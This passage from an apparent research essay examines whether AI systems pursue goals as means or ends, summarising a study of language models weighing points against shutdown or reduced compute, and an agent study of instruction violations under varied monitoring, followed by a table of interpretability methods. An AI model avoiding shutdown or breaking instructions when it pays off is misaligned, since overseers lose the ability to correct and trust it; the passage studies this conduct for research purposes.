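Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tried to separate means from ends directly. The models they tested earned 1, 2 or 3 points by picking that number, but picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown or reduced computing power, at a stated intensity. Some versions of the game had further rounds, and in others this was the last. A model that avoids shutdown only in order to score later has no reason to avoid it in the final round, just as a spare queen has no use in a game already won. The responses varied between models and did not fit a purely strategic explanation. They are also not good evidence that the models treated avoiding the penalties as an end, since only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and penalty showed a coherent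 trade-off.

A model's actions may be more informative than its answers. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) ran ten models as agents on a computer, where breaking an instruction could help with certain goals. They varied the usefulness of the violation, the monitoring, the stakes and the clarity of the instruction. Violations were rare across 1,680 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the violations. Varying an action's usefulness while keeping the rest of the task fixed is the right kind of test, because an agent that wants something only as a means should lose interest in it when it stops being useful.

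These studies support using their methods outside games more than they support extending their conclusion about material. That conclusion depends on an exactly known reward and a value output trained to predict it, and a language model has neither.

### What each method can establish

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | A layer contains the material balance in a form the probe can read | Whether the network uses it, as a means or otherwise |
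| Value regression | The average weight of material in the value output over a chosen set of positions, and how it changes in training | Whether the weight reflects an estimate of the result, an extra bonus or features that accompany material |
| Consistency test | Whether the value output drifts downwards while a side holds extra material | Whether the drift is an internal reward or an error that fades towards the end of the game |
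| Interventions, such as activation patching | Whether changing the material signal changes the value or the move, and whether the effect disappears once the win is certain | Why the signal has that effect, since both a means and an end would raise the value |
| Changed environments | Whether the weight on material follows its new usefulness, and how quickly | Whether a weight that lingers is a lasting end or slow learning |
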